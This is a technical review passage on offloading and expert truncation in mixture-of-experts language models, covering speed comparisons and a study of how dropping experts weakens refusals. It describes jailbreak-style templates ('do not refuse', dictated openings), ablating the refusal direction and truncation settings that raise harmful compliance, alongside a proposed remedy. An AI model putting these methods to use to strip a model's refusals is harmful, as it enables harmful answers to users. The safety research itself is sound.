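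The drive isn't always the main limit on speed. In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Sakura Sky, describes running a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on his work laptop, which had 61 GB of RAM, an ordinary SSD and no GPU that the program could use. Somebody had deleted almost half the model's experts, leaving 150 billion parameters in 84.7 GB. Stevens expected the drive to be the main limit, but reading from it took less than 11 seconds of the three minutes needed to generate 200 tokens. An infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed from 1.11 to about 1.18 tokens per second.

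Stevens expects faster storage to help just as little on other machines with similar drives, but that seems right only for machines with a similar amount of RAM and a similarly slow processor. His RAM could hold up to 70% of the model, so most experts didn't have to come from the drive, and without a GPU everything else took a long time. On the MacBook, RAM could hold about a sixth of the experts and the GPU was fast, so reading experts from the drive took more than half the time. The documentation of the program Stevens used describes a third machine, on which one token takes 24 seconds and the drive is the bottleneck.

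Some projects described as SSD streaming keep their experts in RAM. Strata runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, on an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of memory. According to Hackaday, its developer reports 50 to 90 tokens per second, depending on the quantisation. Frequently used experts stay on the GPU and the full set normally sits in system RAM, while the SSD holds a lookup table of about 29 GB. Strata also drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, which saves time if the drafts are good. The same technique did not speed up flash-moe, because each drafted token needed its own experts from the drive.

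Hackaday writes that the model has 24,576 experts, of which a token needs only ten. However, 24,576 is the total across all layers, while a token uses ten experts in each layer. If the model has, for example, 48 layers of 512 experts each, which gives the same total, a token uses 480 experts. That is about 2% of the total, rather than the 0.04% obtained by dividing ten by 24,576.

The same model shows how much memory a user can save by offloading. Rapid-MLX's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next 4bit*, a version for Macs that holds all the weights in memory, takes up about 99 GB and needs a machine with at least 128 GB. Slotstream, a program for Macs, instead streams the experts of a 4-bit version from the SSD. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next MLX 4-bit (mirror)*, from Slotstream's developer, carloslfu, provides an exact copy of the files, and the program checks each one against a hash, a short code that changes if the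 file does. This check confirms that a user has the intended 4-bit weights, but not that they behave like the original weights.

### Comparing the reported speeds

The speeds of these systems are hard to compare because they ran different models on different machines, and nearly all the figures come from the developers. Many of the systems also combined offloading with changes to the model, and the last column of the table shows which ones.

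| Source | Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliseev and Mazur | T4, RTX 3060 or laptop RTX 3080 | Mixtral-8x7B | 2–3 | quantised |
| Huang and colleagues | RTX 4090, 24-core CPU | Mixtral-8x7B | 4.8 | none |
| Yang and colleagues | RTX 5090 server | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77–83 | none |
| Yang and colleagues | RTX 5090 server | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | 22–25 | none (released at 4 bits) |
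| Yang and colleagues | Laptop, RTX 4060 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 39.3 | quantised to 4 bits |
| Yang and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 workstation | GLM-5.2 (753B) | 14.9 | quantised to 4 bits |
| Wang and colleagues | Two CPUs, RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 21.5 | none (released at 8 bits) |
| Wang and colleagues | Two CPUs, RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 28 | quantised to 4 bits |
| fiveangle | MacBook Pro, 48 GB | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.36 | quantised to 4 bits, 4 experts instead of 10 |
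| fiveangle | MacBook Pro, 48 GB | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.74 | quantised to 2 bits, 4 experts instead of 10 |
| Stevens | Laptop without usable GPU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cut to 150B | 1.11 | almost half the experts deleted |
| Hackaday | RTX 5070, 12 GB | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125B) | 50–90 | varies with the version |

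## When offloading changes the model's answers

Offloading is exact if the program runs the experts the router picks, with unaltered weights, on their usual input vector. It then computes the same function as a program that holds the whole model in GPU memory, so a safety result for one should hold for the other. Some programs instead compute something slightly different to avoid waiting for experts that aren't in GPU memory.

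Exact offloading preserves the answers of the stored copy of the model. If that copy is 4-bit, its answers may differ from those of the full model.

*MELINOE* (Raje, Nayak and Joshi, 2026) lists benchmark scores for three exact systems, all identical to the original model's to the last digit. It explains that these systems perform the same because they don't change the weights. But the scores look copied from the original model rather than measured separately, because even exact systems differ slightly in their arithmetic.

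### Arithmetic noise

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions in a long sum affects the total. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can only represent even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 258. Programs usually keep running sums at 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

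CPUs and GPUs add up the terms in a matrix multiplication in different orders, and so do different GPU kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic), so moving an expert to the CPU can change the last digits of its output. Some kernels also round the activations, the numbers that pass through the model. For instance, llama.cpp often converts them to 8 bits before multiplying them by quantised weights. This rounding usually causes a larger error than reordering a sum, and the error recurs in every run, so it is more like a small change to the model than like noise.

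Tiny numerical differences matter most when the router scores two experts almost equally. Suppose the model runs the ten highest-scoring experts, and the tenth and eleventh score 0.02001 and 0.02000. A change in the fifth decimal place can swap them, and their outputs may differ much more than their scores. The choice between two nearly tied next tokens can flip in the same way, and the model then continues the answer from a different text.

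Two exact systems can therefore answer the same prompt differently. There is no obvious reason for reordered sums to favour harmful answers over refusals, so the harmful compliance rate should change only a little, in either direction. Potraghloo and colleagues saw a difference of 2.75 percentage points when they reordered their requests, which gives an idea of the size to expect. A much larger difference would suggest that the program isn't exact.

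### Exact and lossy speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, the drafting technique that Strata uses, can also be exact. Let q(x) be the probability that a cheap draft model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the full model gives it. For each position:

1. The draft model samples a token x from q.
2. The full model computes p.
3. The program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
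4. If it rejects x, it samples a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q), and discards the rest of the draft.

The probability that x comes out is then

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

where the first term covers accepted drafts and the second covers replacements.

Suppose the full model would begin an answer with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, while the draft model's probabilities are 40% and 60%. The program accepts every drafted "Sorry" and half of the drafted "Sure"s, and replaces the other half with "Sorry". The answer then begins with "Sorry" 40% + 30% = 70% of the time, the same as for the full model alone. Using a draft model with no safety training wouldn't change this, but the program would reject more drafts and run more slowly.

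Lossy variants save time by accepting more drafts. If the program accepted any token to which the full model assigns a probability of at least 20%, it would accept every draft in this example, and 60% of the answers would begin with "Sure".

### Using all the experts only when the model is unsure

*MoBiLE* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model with half its experts as the draft model. If the draft model's most likely next token has a probability above 0.7, the program samples from the draft model without running the full one. Otherwise it runs the token again with all the usual experts.

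This rule measures how confident the half-expert model is, which is different from whether the full model agrees. If the half-expert model gives "Sure" 80% and the full model would give "Sorry" 80%, MoBiLE will usually answer "Sure". Whether such cases are common is an empirical question, and Zhao and colleagues only tested mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval):

| Model and test | All usual experts | Half the experts | MoBiLE | Tokens run again |
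|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, GSM8K | 64.1% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 11% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, HumanEval | 26.2% | 14.6% | 25.6% | 11% |
| OLMoE, GSM8K | 51.5% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 21% |
| OLMoE, HumanEval | 11.6% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 12% |

Running a small share of tokens again recovers nearly all the loss in programming but only a little over half of it in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues call the remaining loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.7 points that OLMoE loses on GSM8K. MoBiLE also has no separate KV cache for the half-expert model, so a token that runs again presumably attends to keys and values that the half-expert model computed for earlier tokens. Even the tokens that run again may therefore differ from those the full model would produce.

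For refusal, the closest evidence comes from Potraghloo and colleagues, who ran these two models with fewer experts.

### Replacing a missing expert

In models that run many experts per token, the lowest-scoring experts that the router chooses often score barely higher than experts it leaves out. *SMoE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to avoid loading some of the chosen experts. Let s be the score of the best expert that the router did not choose, and α a tolerance. If a chosen expert is missing from the cache and scores below (1 + α)s, the program can replace it with an unchosen cached expert that scores above (1 − α)s. With s = 0.04 and α = 0.25, a cached expert with a score of 0.035 could replace a missing one with a score of 0.045, but an expert that scores above 0.05 always runs. If the cache holds no suitable substitute, the program loads the original expert or runs it on the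 CPU.

Zhu and colleagues describe the substitutes as functionally similar, but their rule compares only the scores. Two experts with similar scores for a token can still process it very differently. *BuddyMoE* (2025) describes a more direct method that prepares a table of similar experts in advance, based on how often the router picks them together and how similar their outputs are.

On Qwen2-57B-A14B with α = 0.25, substitution hardly changed the GSM8K score (85.7% to 85.6%). The score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.3% to 67.7%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, the score fell from 8.52 to 8.37, while dropping the same experts without replacement lowered it to 7.40. Scores on individual MT-Bench questions varied more as α increased, especially for coding, so particular answers can change even when the average stays steady.

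With this kind of method, the answer to a prompt also depends on what is in the cache, which varies with how much memory the graphics card has and with the text so far. When SMoE serves several requests at once, it can replace one request's expert with an expert that another request needs anyway, so one user's prompt can affect another user's answer. Results from a safety test that used short, separate prompts on a machine with a large cache may therefore not hold for the same program in a long conversation or on a smaller machine.

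### Using an old input or a less precise copy

*DAOP* (Zhang, Aggarwal and Mitra, 2025) starts the CPU's work one layer early. After the first few layers, the program guesses the next layer's experts the same way Eliseev and Mazur's does, but its guess decides which experts run. On Mixtral, the predictions were right 84% of the time on average. If a predicted expert is on the CPU, it processes the current layer's vector instead of the updated one it would normally receive. When both of a token's predicted experts are on the CPU, the program replaces the lower-scoring one with the next-best expert on the GPU, if there is a suitable one.

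The effect grows as less of the model fits on the GPU:

| Experts in GPU memory | Mixtral, GSM8K | Phi-3.5-MoE, GSM8K | Mixtral, TruthfulQA | Phi-3.5-MoE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 58.9 | 86.9 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| 62.5% | 51.5 | 82.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| 50% | 48.1 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| 37.5% | 41.8 | 81.3 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| 25% | 33.5 | 74.1 | 48.5 | 49.5 |

With a quarter of its experts on the GPU, Mixtral loses more than 40% of its GSM8K score, while its TriviaQA score falls only from 71.6% to 69.1%. Testing only on TriviaQA would make the method look nearly harmless.

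TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, is the closest thing to a safety test in these papers. At the smallest cache size, the score rises for Mixtral and falls for Phi. The measure is crude here because it counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so rewording can change the score without making the answer more or less truthful.

Zhang, Aggarwal and Mitra also report almost unchanged scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on five commonsense tests. But these tests use only the first output token, which comes from prefill, and DAOP makes its approximations during decode, so they miss the effect of those approximations. A safety test that scores a single token, as some multiple-choice bias tests do, would miss it too.

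HOBBIT keeps the router's choice but may load a less precise copy of an expert that isn't in the cache. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rank a token's chosen experts by weight and add up the weights of all the experts ranked above the missing one. The program loads the high-precision copy if the total is at most 0.6, loads the low-precision copy if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and skips the expert if it is above 0.9. Mixtral runs two experts per token, and the top one always runs at high precision because no expert ranks above it. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a missing second expert runs at low precision, and if they are 0.95 and 0.05, it doesn't run at all.

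By this rule, 67% of Mixtral's chosen experts need high precision, 30% can use low precision and 3% can be skipped. The actual share of low-precision experts should be smaller, since the rule applies only to experts that are missing from the cache. The survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as small. As with SMoE, though, the same token can get a different result depending on what is in the cache.

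### Training the model to reuse its experts

MELINOE changes the model before anyone offloads it. Raje and colleagues fine-tune the router and parts of the experts so that the model uses fewer different experts within each text. They add two terms to the usual training loss. The first simulates a cache by keeping a record c of recent requests, in which older requests gradually count for less. For each token and layer, the penalty is

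Σ (1 − cᵢ), summed over the experts that the router requests

so requesting an expert that the model has used recently costs less. The second term penalises the new router for ranking experts in a different order from the original router, which helps to prevent the model from using the same few experts for everything.

Raje and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, which cut transfers per layer from 727 to 240 over 64 generated tokens. The program can then run every expert the router picks, so the offloading itself could be exact, but fine-tuning has changed the model. They also store the experts at 4 bits.

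The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals in all six comparisons. Mixtral, for example, went from 77.2% to 79.2% on GSM8K. But Raje and colleagues fine-tuned them on the training data of the two benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of general instructions called Dolly15K. The originals had no such training. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the two extra terms.

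No term in the loss specifically rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. The ranking term preserves the router's ranking of experts on the training texts, which are instructions and mathematics problems, but this effect may or may not extend to harmful requests.

### What the developers tested

| Source | Models | Tests of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-MoE-16B, XVERSE-MoE-A4.2B, Qwen2-57B-A14B | Exams, general knowledge, reading, word meanings, mathematics, coding, conversation |
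| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE | Mathematics, coding |
| Zhang, Aggarwal and Mitra | Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE | Common sense, exams, general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, TruthfulQA |
| Raje and colleagues | OLMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE, Mixtral-8x7B | General instructions, mathematics |

None of these four papers measured refusal. Their results show that the approximations often preserve ordinary abilities and sometimes impair mathematics, but not whether they preserve refusals. The DeepSeek model that Zhu and colleagues tested would have been a poor choice for a refusal test anyway, because it is a base model that DeepSeek hadn't yet trained for chat.

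### How flash-moe differs from the full model

The flash-moe demonstration combines exact streaming with changes to the model, and press coverage can hide the difference. TweakTown's *The iPhone 17 Pro can run a 400B parameter Large Language Model* mentions the 2-bit quantisation but describes the model as having 17 billion active parameters. The full Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has that many with ten routed experts per layer, but flash-moe runs only four, as AI Beat's *397 billion parameters one laptop* (2026) points out. Dropping six experts in each of 60 layers removes about 4.5 billion weights from the computation, leaving about 12.5 billion active parameters.

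| | Full model as released | flash-moe, 2-bit version | flash-moe, 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer and token | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | about 12.5 billion | about 12.5 billion |
| Bits per expert weight | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Bits per other weight | 16 | probably about 4 | probably about 4 |
| Size | 794 GB | 120 GB | 209 GB |

The fourth row is an estimate. Willison writes that the 5.5 GB of weights outside the experts keep their original precision. But the model has about 10 billion weights outside its routed experts, which would take up about 20 GB at 16 bits. At 5.5 GB, they have little more than 4 bits each, so "original" probably refers to a 4-bit copy that the project started from. The project also uses its own kernels for Apple's GPUs, which add arithmetic noise.

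The project claims more about quality than its evidence supports. Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* quotes the claim that going from ten experts to four causes "no quality degradation". The project's write-up also described 2-bit output as indistinguishable from 4-bit output in its evaluations, but those evaluations had missed the broken tool calling. Evaluations that miss such a serious failure in an ordinary ability would also be weak evidence about refusal. Comparing a 2-bit copy with a 4-bit one also doesn't show how either differs from the full model.

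An exact version of flash-moe would keep the 16-bit weights on the drive and run all ten experts. It would need 794 GB of storage and would use about 15 GB of routed-expert weights for each token, more than nine times as much as the 4-bit version uses.

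## Running fewer experts per token

flash-moe runs four experts per layer in a model that Qwen trained to use ten. This technique, expert truncation, needs no new weights, only a lower value of k. It doesn't save storage, because every expert has to stay available for later tokens, as *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out. It does save reading and arithmetic.

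Developers rarely train a model to work with different numbers of experts, according to *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025). Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a model behaves the same with fewer experts.

### Three rules for dropping experts

Truncation keeps the k′ highest-scoring experts for every token, where k′ is smaller than the trained k. Two other rules let the number of experts vary from token to token. Suppose the experts the router picked have weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₖ.

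Threshold skipping drops experts whose weight is small compared with the top one. It keeps expert i if

wᵢ ≥ β · w₁

Top-p routing adds up the weights from the top and stops once the total reaches p. It keeps the smallest number of experts, i, for which

w₁ + w₂ + … + wᵢ ≥ p

*Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (2024) proposed top-p routing as part of training, with an extra loss term that discourages the model from using many experts. Others now apply the rule to models trained with a fixed k. Kim and colleagues do this and cap the number of experts per token at k, so the rule can only reduce computation.

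The table shows how many of four experts each rule keeps for four invented tokens:

| Scores of the chosen experts | Truncation to three | Threshold skipping, β = 0.4 | Top-p routing, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.30, 0.26, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, all four scores are high and similar. Threshold skipping keeps every expert because none scores far below the top one, while top-p routing stops after two because their combined score is already large enough.

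### Why small batches gain most

Each decode step has to read every expert that any request in the batch uses. Suppose each token picks k of E experts evenly and independently, which *SlimWise* (2026) assumes for its estimate. A token then leaves out a particular expert with probability 1 − k/E, and all B tokens in a batch leave it out with probability (1 − k/E)ᴮ. The expected number of different experts to read is

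E × (1 − (1 − k/E)ᴮ)

In a large batch, the tokens together use nearly all the experts whether each token uses four or three, so running fewer experts per token saves almost nothing. Drafting several tokens at once, as in speculative decoding, has a similar effect to a larger batch. *XShare* (2026) reports that 60% to 95% of experts are in use under batching and speculative decoding.

Potraghloo and colleagues counted the experts that Qwen1.5-MoE reads per layer and timed the model on an RTX A6000:

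| Requests in the batch | Experts read, k = 4 | Experts read, k′ = 3 | Expert weights saved | Decode speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| 32 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 128 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The gain peaks at eight requests rather than one because of the shared expert, which is as wide as four routed experts. The GPU reads it once per step, whatever the batch size. For a single request, it makes up half the expert weights read, so dropping one of the four routed experts cuts that reading by only an eighth. Routed experts also take up only a third of the GPU's time with one request, compared with 63% with eight.

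People running a model at home usually use a batch size of one. If the model fits in GPU memory, running about two thirds of the usual experts per token speeds up decoding by only 7% on Qwen1.5-MoE, 14% on OLMoE and 3% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The gain should be much larger with offloading, because most of the time is then spent reading routed experts from slow memory. Going from ten experts per token to four cuts the routed-expert bytes in the time-per-token formula by 60%.

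### The case based on accuracy

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, reduced the number of experts run per token (k) in nine models from nine families. They tested the models on eleven benchmarks, four multiple-choice and seven with written answers in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. With k cut to two thirds of its original value, rounded up, the models kept 98.8% of their original scores on average. In six of the 27 combinations of model and task type, the score stayed the same or rose. They recommend the two-thirds setting as a starting point.

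For four of the models, they also give average scores at two lower values of k:

| Model | Trained k | Moderate cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5 (8 experts) | 65.4 (5) | 53.0 (3) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 72.8 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 68.4 (4) |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 59.5 (6) | 57.9 (4) | 39.4 (2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.9 (4) | 67.8 (3) | 64.8 (2) |

As the number of experts per token is reduced, scores hold up well at first and then fall quickly. GPT-OSS-20B keeps 96.3% of its mathematics and coding score with two experts per token but only 6.0% with one. With two experts per token instead of eight, Qwen3-30B-A3B keeps 60.4% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 13.5% in mathematics and coding. Chen and colleagues explain that errors build up in a long answer because each token becomes context for the next. A multiple-choice test can therefore understate the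 damage from a large reduction in experts.

Larger models kept more of their performance when running far fewer experts per token. On four hard tests, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 running three experts per token instead of eight kept 76.7% of its score, and the 30-billion-parameter version kept 62.3%. A version that also processes images did worse than the text-only one.

These results bear on the claim that flash-moe loses no quality with four experts instead of ten. Like flash-moe's model, Qwen3-Next has 512 experts and normally runs ten per token. It lost 4.3 points when it ran only four. On AIME-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, its score fell from 67.1% to 58.8%. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports results on 2,000 questions for flash-moe's own model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model lost nothing with eight experts,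 but its score fell from 89.5% to 87.4% with five. Adjusting the weights of the five kept experts reduced the drop to 0.55 points, which could be due to chance.

Letting the number of experts vary by token or layer helped little at moderate cuts. Chen and colleagues compared truncation with the best of four such rules at the same average number of experts. The best rule scored between 0.5 points lower and 0.7 points higher at the moderate cut, and 0.9 to 3.0 points higher at the deep one. They chose the best rule each time using the same scores they report, so the real advantage may be smaller.

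### What happened to refusal

None of those eleven benchmarks includes a harmful request. Potraghloo and colleagues tested refusal at the setting that Chen and colleagues recommend, changing only the number of experts per token. They gave nine models the 472 harmful requests described earlier, both plainly and inside two templates. One template tells the model not to refuse, and the other dictates how the answer starts.

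The table gives the harmful compliance rate of seven models before and after truncation, as labelled by Llama Guard 3. An asterisk marks a change that remains statistically significant after correcting for 21 comparisons.

| Model | Experts per token | Rescales weights | Plain requests | Told not to refuse | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | no | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0* | 79.9 → 86.7* |
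| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | no | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7* | 30.9 → 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | no | 12.3 → 15.7* | 43.6 → 50.2* | 45.3 → 43.0 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | yes | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.6 | 58.5 → 65.3* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | yes | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | yes | 37.3 → 32.4* | 86.9 → 81.6* | 91.7 → 91.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | yes | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.7* | 5.5 → 1.9* |

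Under the template that tells the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance rate rose by 18.4 percentage points, OLMoE's by 9.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by 6.6. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.6, 0.7 and 1.8 points, so an accuracy check would have given little warning. Under the same template, Ling-lite and GPT-OSS did not change significantly, while Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer. The two models added later, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, showed no significant change at this setting either.

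The result also depends on how the request is worded. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change: 14 answers became harmful and 14 became safe. With a third template, a role play, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate rose by 13.1 points and Qwen1.5-MoE's fell by 4.5. On a separate set of plainly unsafe prompts, Qwen1.5-MoE's refusal rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.5%. Someone who tested this model with plain requests alone would have concluded that truncation was harmless.

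Deeper cuts made the three affected models worse. On OLMoE, the rise under the first template was 9.5 points with six experts, 22.0 with five and 36.0 with four. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it was 22.3 points with two experts. MoBiLE uses these two models as its draft models, with the same halved expert counts of four and two. It runs a token again only when the draft model's confidence is low, and nobody has tested whether that restores the lost refusals.

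The three rules for dropping experts also differ. Potraghloo and colleagues set threshold skipping and top-p routing to keep about as many experts per generated token as truncation did:

| Rule | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | +18.4 pp | +6.6 pp | +9.5 pp |
| Top-p routing | +30.1 pp | +11.2 pp | +8.9 pp |
| Threshold skipping | −1.9 pp | +1.3 pp | +1.9 pp |

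None of the changes under threshold skipping is significant, likely because it keeps more experts at the last token of the prompt, whose output determines the first word of the answer. On Qwen1.5-MoE, threshold skipping kept an average of 3.4 experts there, compared with 3 for truncation and 2.4 for top-p routing. Threshold skipping isn't safe in general, though, since it raised OLMoE's rate by 15.0 points at an earlier, stricter setting.

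Lost accuracy alone doesn't explain the rise in compliance, since a 4-bit copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the truncated model but became less compliant.

### Judges, people and rerun noise

Automated judges may label an answer harmful although it contains nothing useful, so Potraghloo and colleagues checked the increases in other ways. The table gives the rise under the template that tells the model not to refuse:

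| Who labelled the answers | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | +18.4 pp | +6.6 pp | +9.5 pp |
| HarmBench classifier | +16.5 pp | +5.3 pp | +8.3 pp |
| People, clearly harmful answers | +13.6 pp | +2.5 pp | not labelled |
| People, partial answers included | +17.0 pp | +4.7 pp | not labelled |

The human labellers counted an answer as partial if the model complied with the request but its answer was vague or unusable. Llama Guard 3 labelled about nine in ten of these partial answers as harmful. Truncation therefore produced some additional answers that were no use to anyone, but most of the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE consists of clearly harmful ones. The 95% interval for that model's human-labelled rise is 9.5 to 19.1 points. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise in clearly harmful answers could be due to chance (p = 0.088), so the evidence for this model is much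 weaker. OLMoE's figure is based on the two automated judges.

Potraghloo and colleagues made four reordered reruns of each original model, and these also changed some labels. In the 84 comparisons for the first seven models, up to 12.5% of the requests got a different label. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the rate stayed within the 2.75 points mentioned earlier. Four of the 84 differences looked significant on their own, about as many as chance would produce.

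The main increases are well outside this range. The rise on Qwen1.5-MoE is between 17.4 and 19.1 points, depending on which of the five runs of the original model is used for comparison. Reruns matter more for small effects. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first run happened to give a higher rate than all four reruns, by as much as 3.6 points. Truncating to four experts seems to lower this model's rate by 0.6 points compared with the first run, but to raise it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five.

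### Where the refusals disappear

On Qwen1.5-MoE, truncation changed the answers to 101 requests from safe to harmful, and 92 of those answers differed from the originals in the first token. To test whether the damage happens at that token, Potraghloo and colleagues removed experts during only part of the process.

Running fewer experts for the prompt and first generated token, then all of them for the rest of the answer, reproduced 91% of the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% on OLMoE. Running all the experts for the prompt and first token, then fewer for the rest, left at most 0.9 points of the rise on any of the three affected models. This fits earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse.

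They then looked at the vector for the last prompt token. In many models, whether the model refuses depends largely on how far this vector points along one direction, called the refusal direction. Researchers typically find it by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing the component along this direction stops a model from refusing.

Truncation moved the vector along this direction towards the harmless side, as if the request had become less objectionable. If truncation weakens refusal through this shift, undoing the shift should restore the refusals, and adding it to the original model should remove them. Both happened:

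| Change to the vector | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the shift in the truncated model | removes 97% of the first-token effect | removes 71% |
| Add the shift to the original model | reproduces 100% | reproduces 75% |

Moving the vector back along random directions did not restore refusal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers two models and only the part of the increase that comes from the first token. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the increase did not come from the first token, so truncation must weaken refusal differently in that model.

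### Models that don't rescale their weights

In a model that doesn't rescale the remaining experts' weights, dropping experts removes their contributions and also lowers the gate mass. Potraghloo and colleagues tested these effects separately. When they kept all the experts but scaled down their weights to match the gate mass that truncation would leave, harmful compliance rose on all three affected models. When they dropped experts and scaled up the remaining weights to restore the gate mass, harmful compliance rose only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

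The results across models fit this explanation. All five models that don't rescale their weights became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts under the template that includes an instruction not to refuse. DeepSeek-MoE-16B needed a cut from six experts to three (+13.8 points), and Qwen2-57B-A14B needed a cut from eight to five (+4.2 points).

Of the four models that rescale, only Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a rise in harmful answers, when it ran two experts per token instead of eight. The rise is probably an artefact. At that setting the model solves 3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, down from 93%, and almost half of the newly "harmful" answers are mostly repeated text. Llama Guard 3 recorded a rise of 24.8 points, but the HarmBench classifier recorded a fall of 4.7 points.

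Rescaling doesn't guarantee safety, though. Ling-lite rescales its weights but still became more compliant when the template set the opening. The four models that rescale are also the newest of the nine, so other differences in training could explain part of the pattern.

The same division affects how far the accuracy study applies. Of the four models in both studies, only DeepSeek-V2-Lite doesn't rescale. Chen and colleagues did not test Qwen1.5-MoE or OLMoE, the models where truncation damaged refusal most.

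### Running all the experts at the start

If most of the damage happens in the prompt and the first tokens, a program can use all the experts there and fewer afterwards. SafeStart, the remedy that Potraghloo and colleagues propose, does this in three steps:

1. The model processes the whole prompt with all k experts.
2. It also uses all k experts in the passes that produce the first eight tokens of the answer.
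3. From then on, the program applies truncation or another rule. The router still picks k experts, but the program gives the lowest-ranked ones a weight of zero and skips reading them.

The first step adds little time because prefill reads nearly all the experts anyway. The time to the first token stayed within 1% of the original model's, though plain truncation would have shortened it slightly.

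To check the remedy on new material, they fixed all its settings and the analysis, then generated answers to 889 requests that had played no part in designing it. The table shows changes relative to the original model under the template that tells it not to refuse, with truncation's figure first and SafeStart's second:

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, 472 requests (pp) | +18.4 / −0.6 | +6.6 / +0.6 | +9.5 / +1.3 |
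| Harmful compliance, 889 new requests (pp) | +21.4 / +0.6 | +5.8 / +2.6 | +10.3 / +0.8 |
| Half the experts, 472 requests (pp) | +22.3 / +0.6 | +13.4 / −0.6 | +36.0 / +0.4 |
| Decode speedup, one request | 7.4% / 5.7% | 3.0% / 2.3% | 14.4% / 11.9% |
| Decode speedup, eight requests | 15.8% / 15.9% | 27.4% / 23.4% | 16.0% / 15.0% |

They had decided in advance to count SafeStart as no worse than the original model if the upper end of a 90% interval was below +3 points. On the new requests, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE passed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed, with an upper end of 4.4 points, and SafeStart removed only a little over half of that model's rise.

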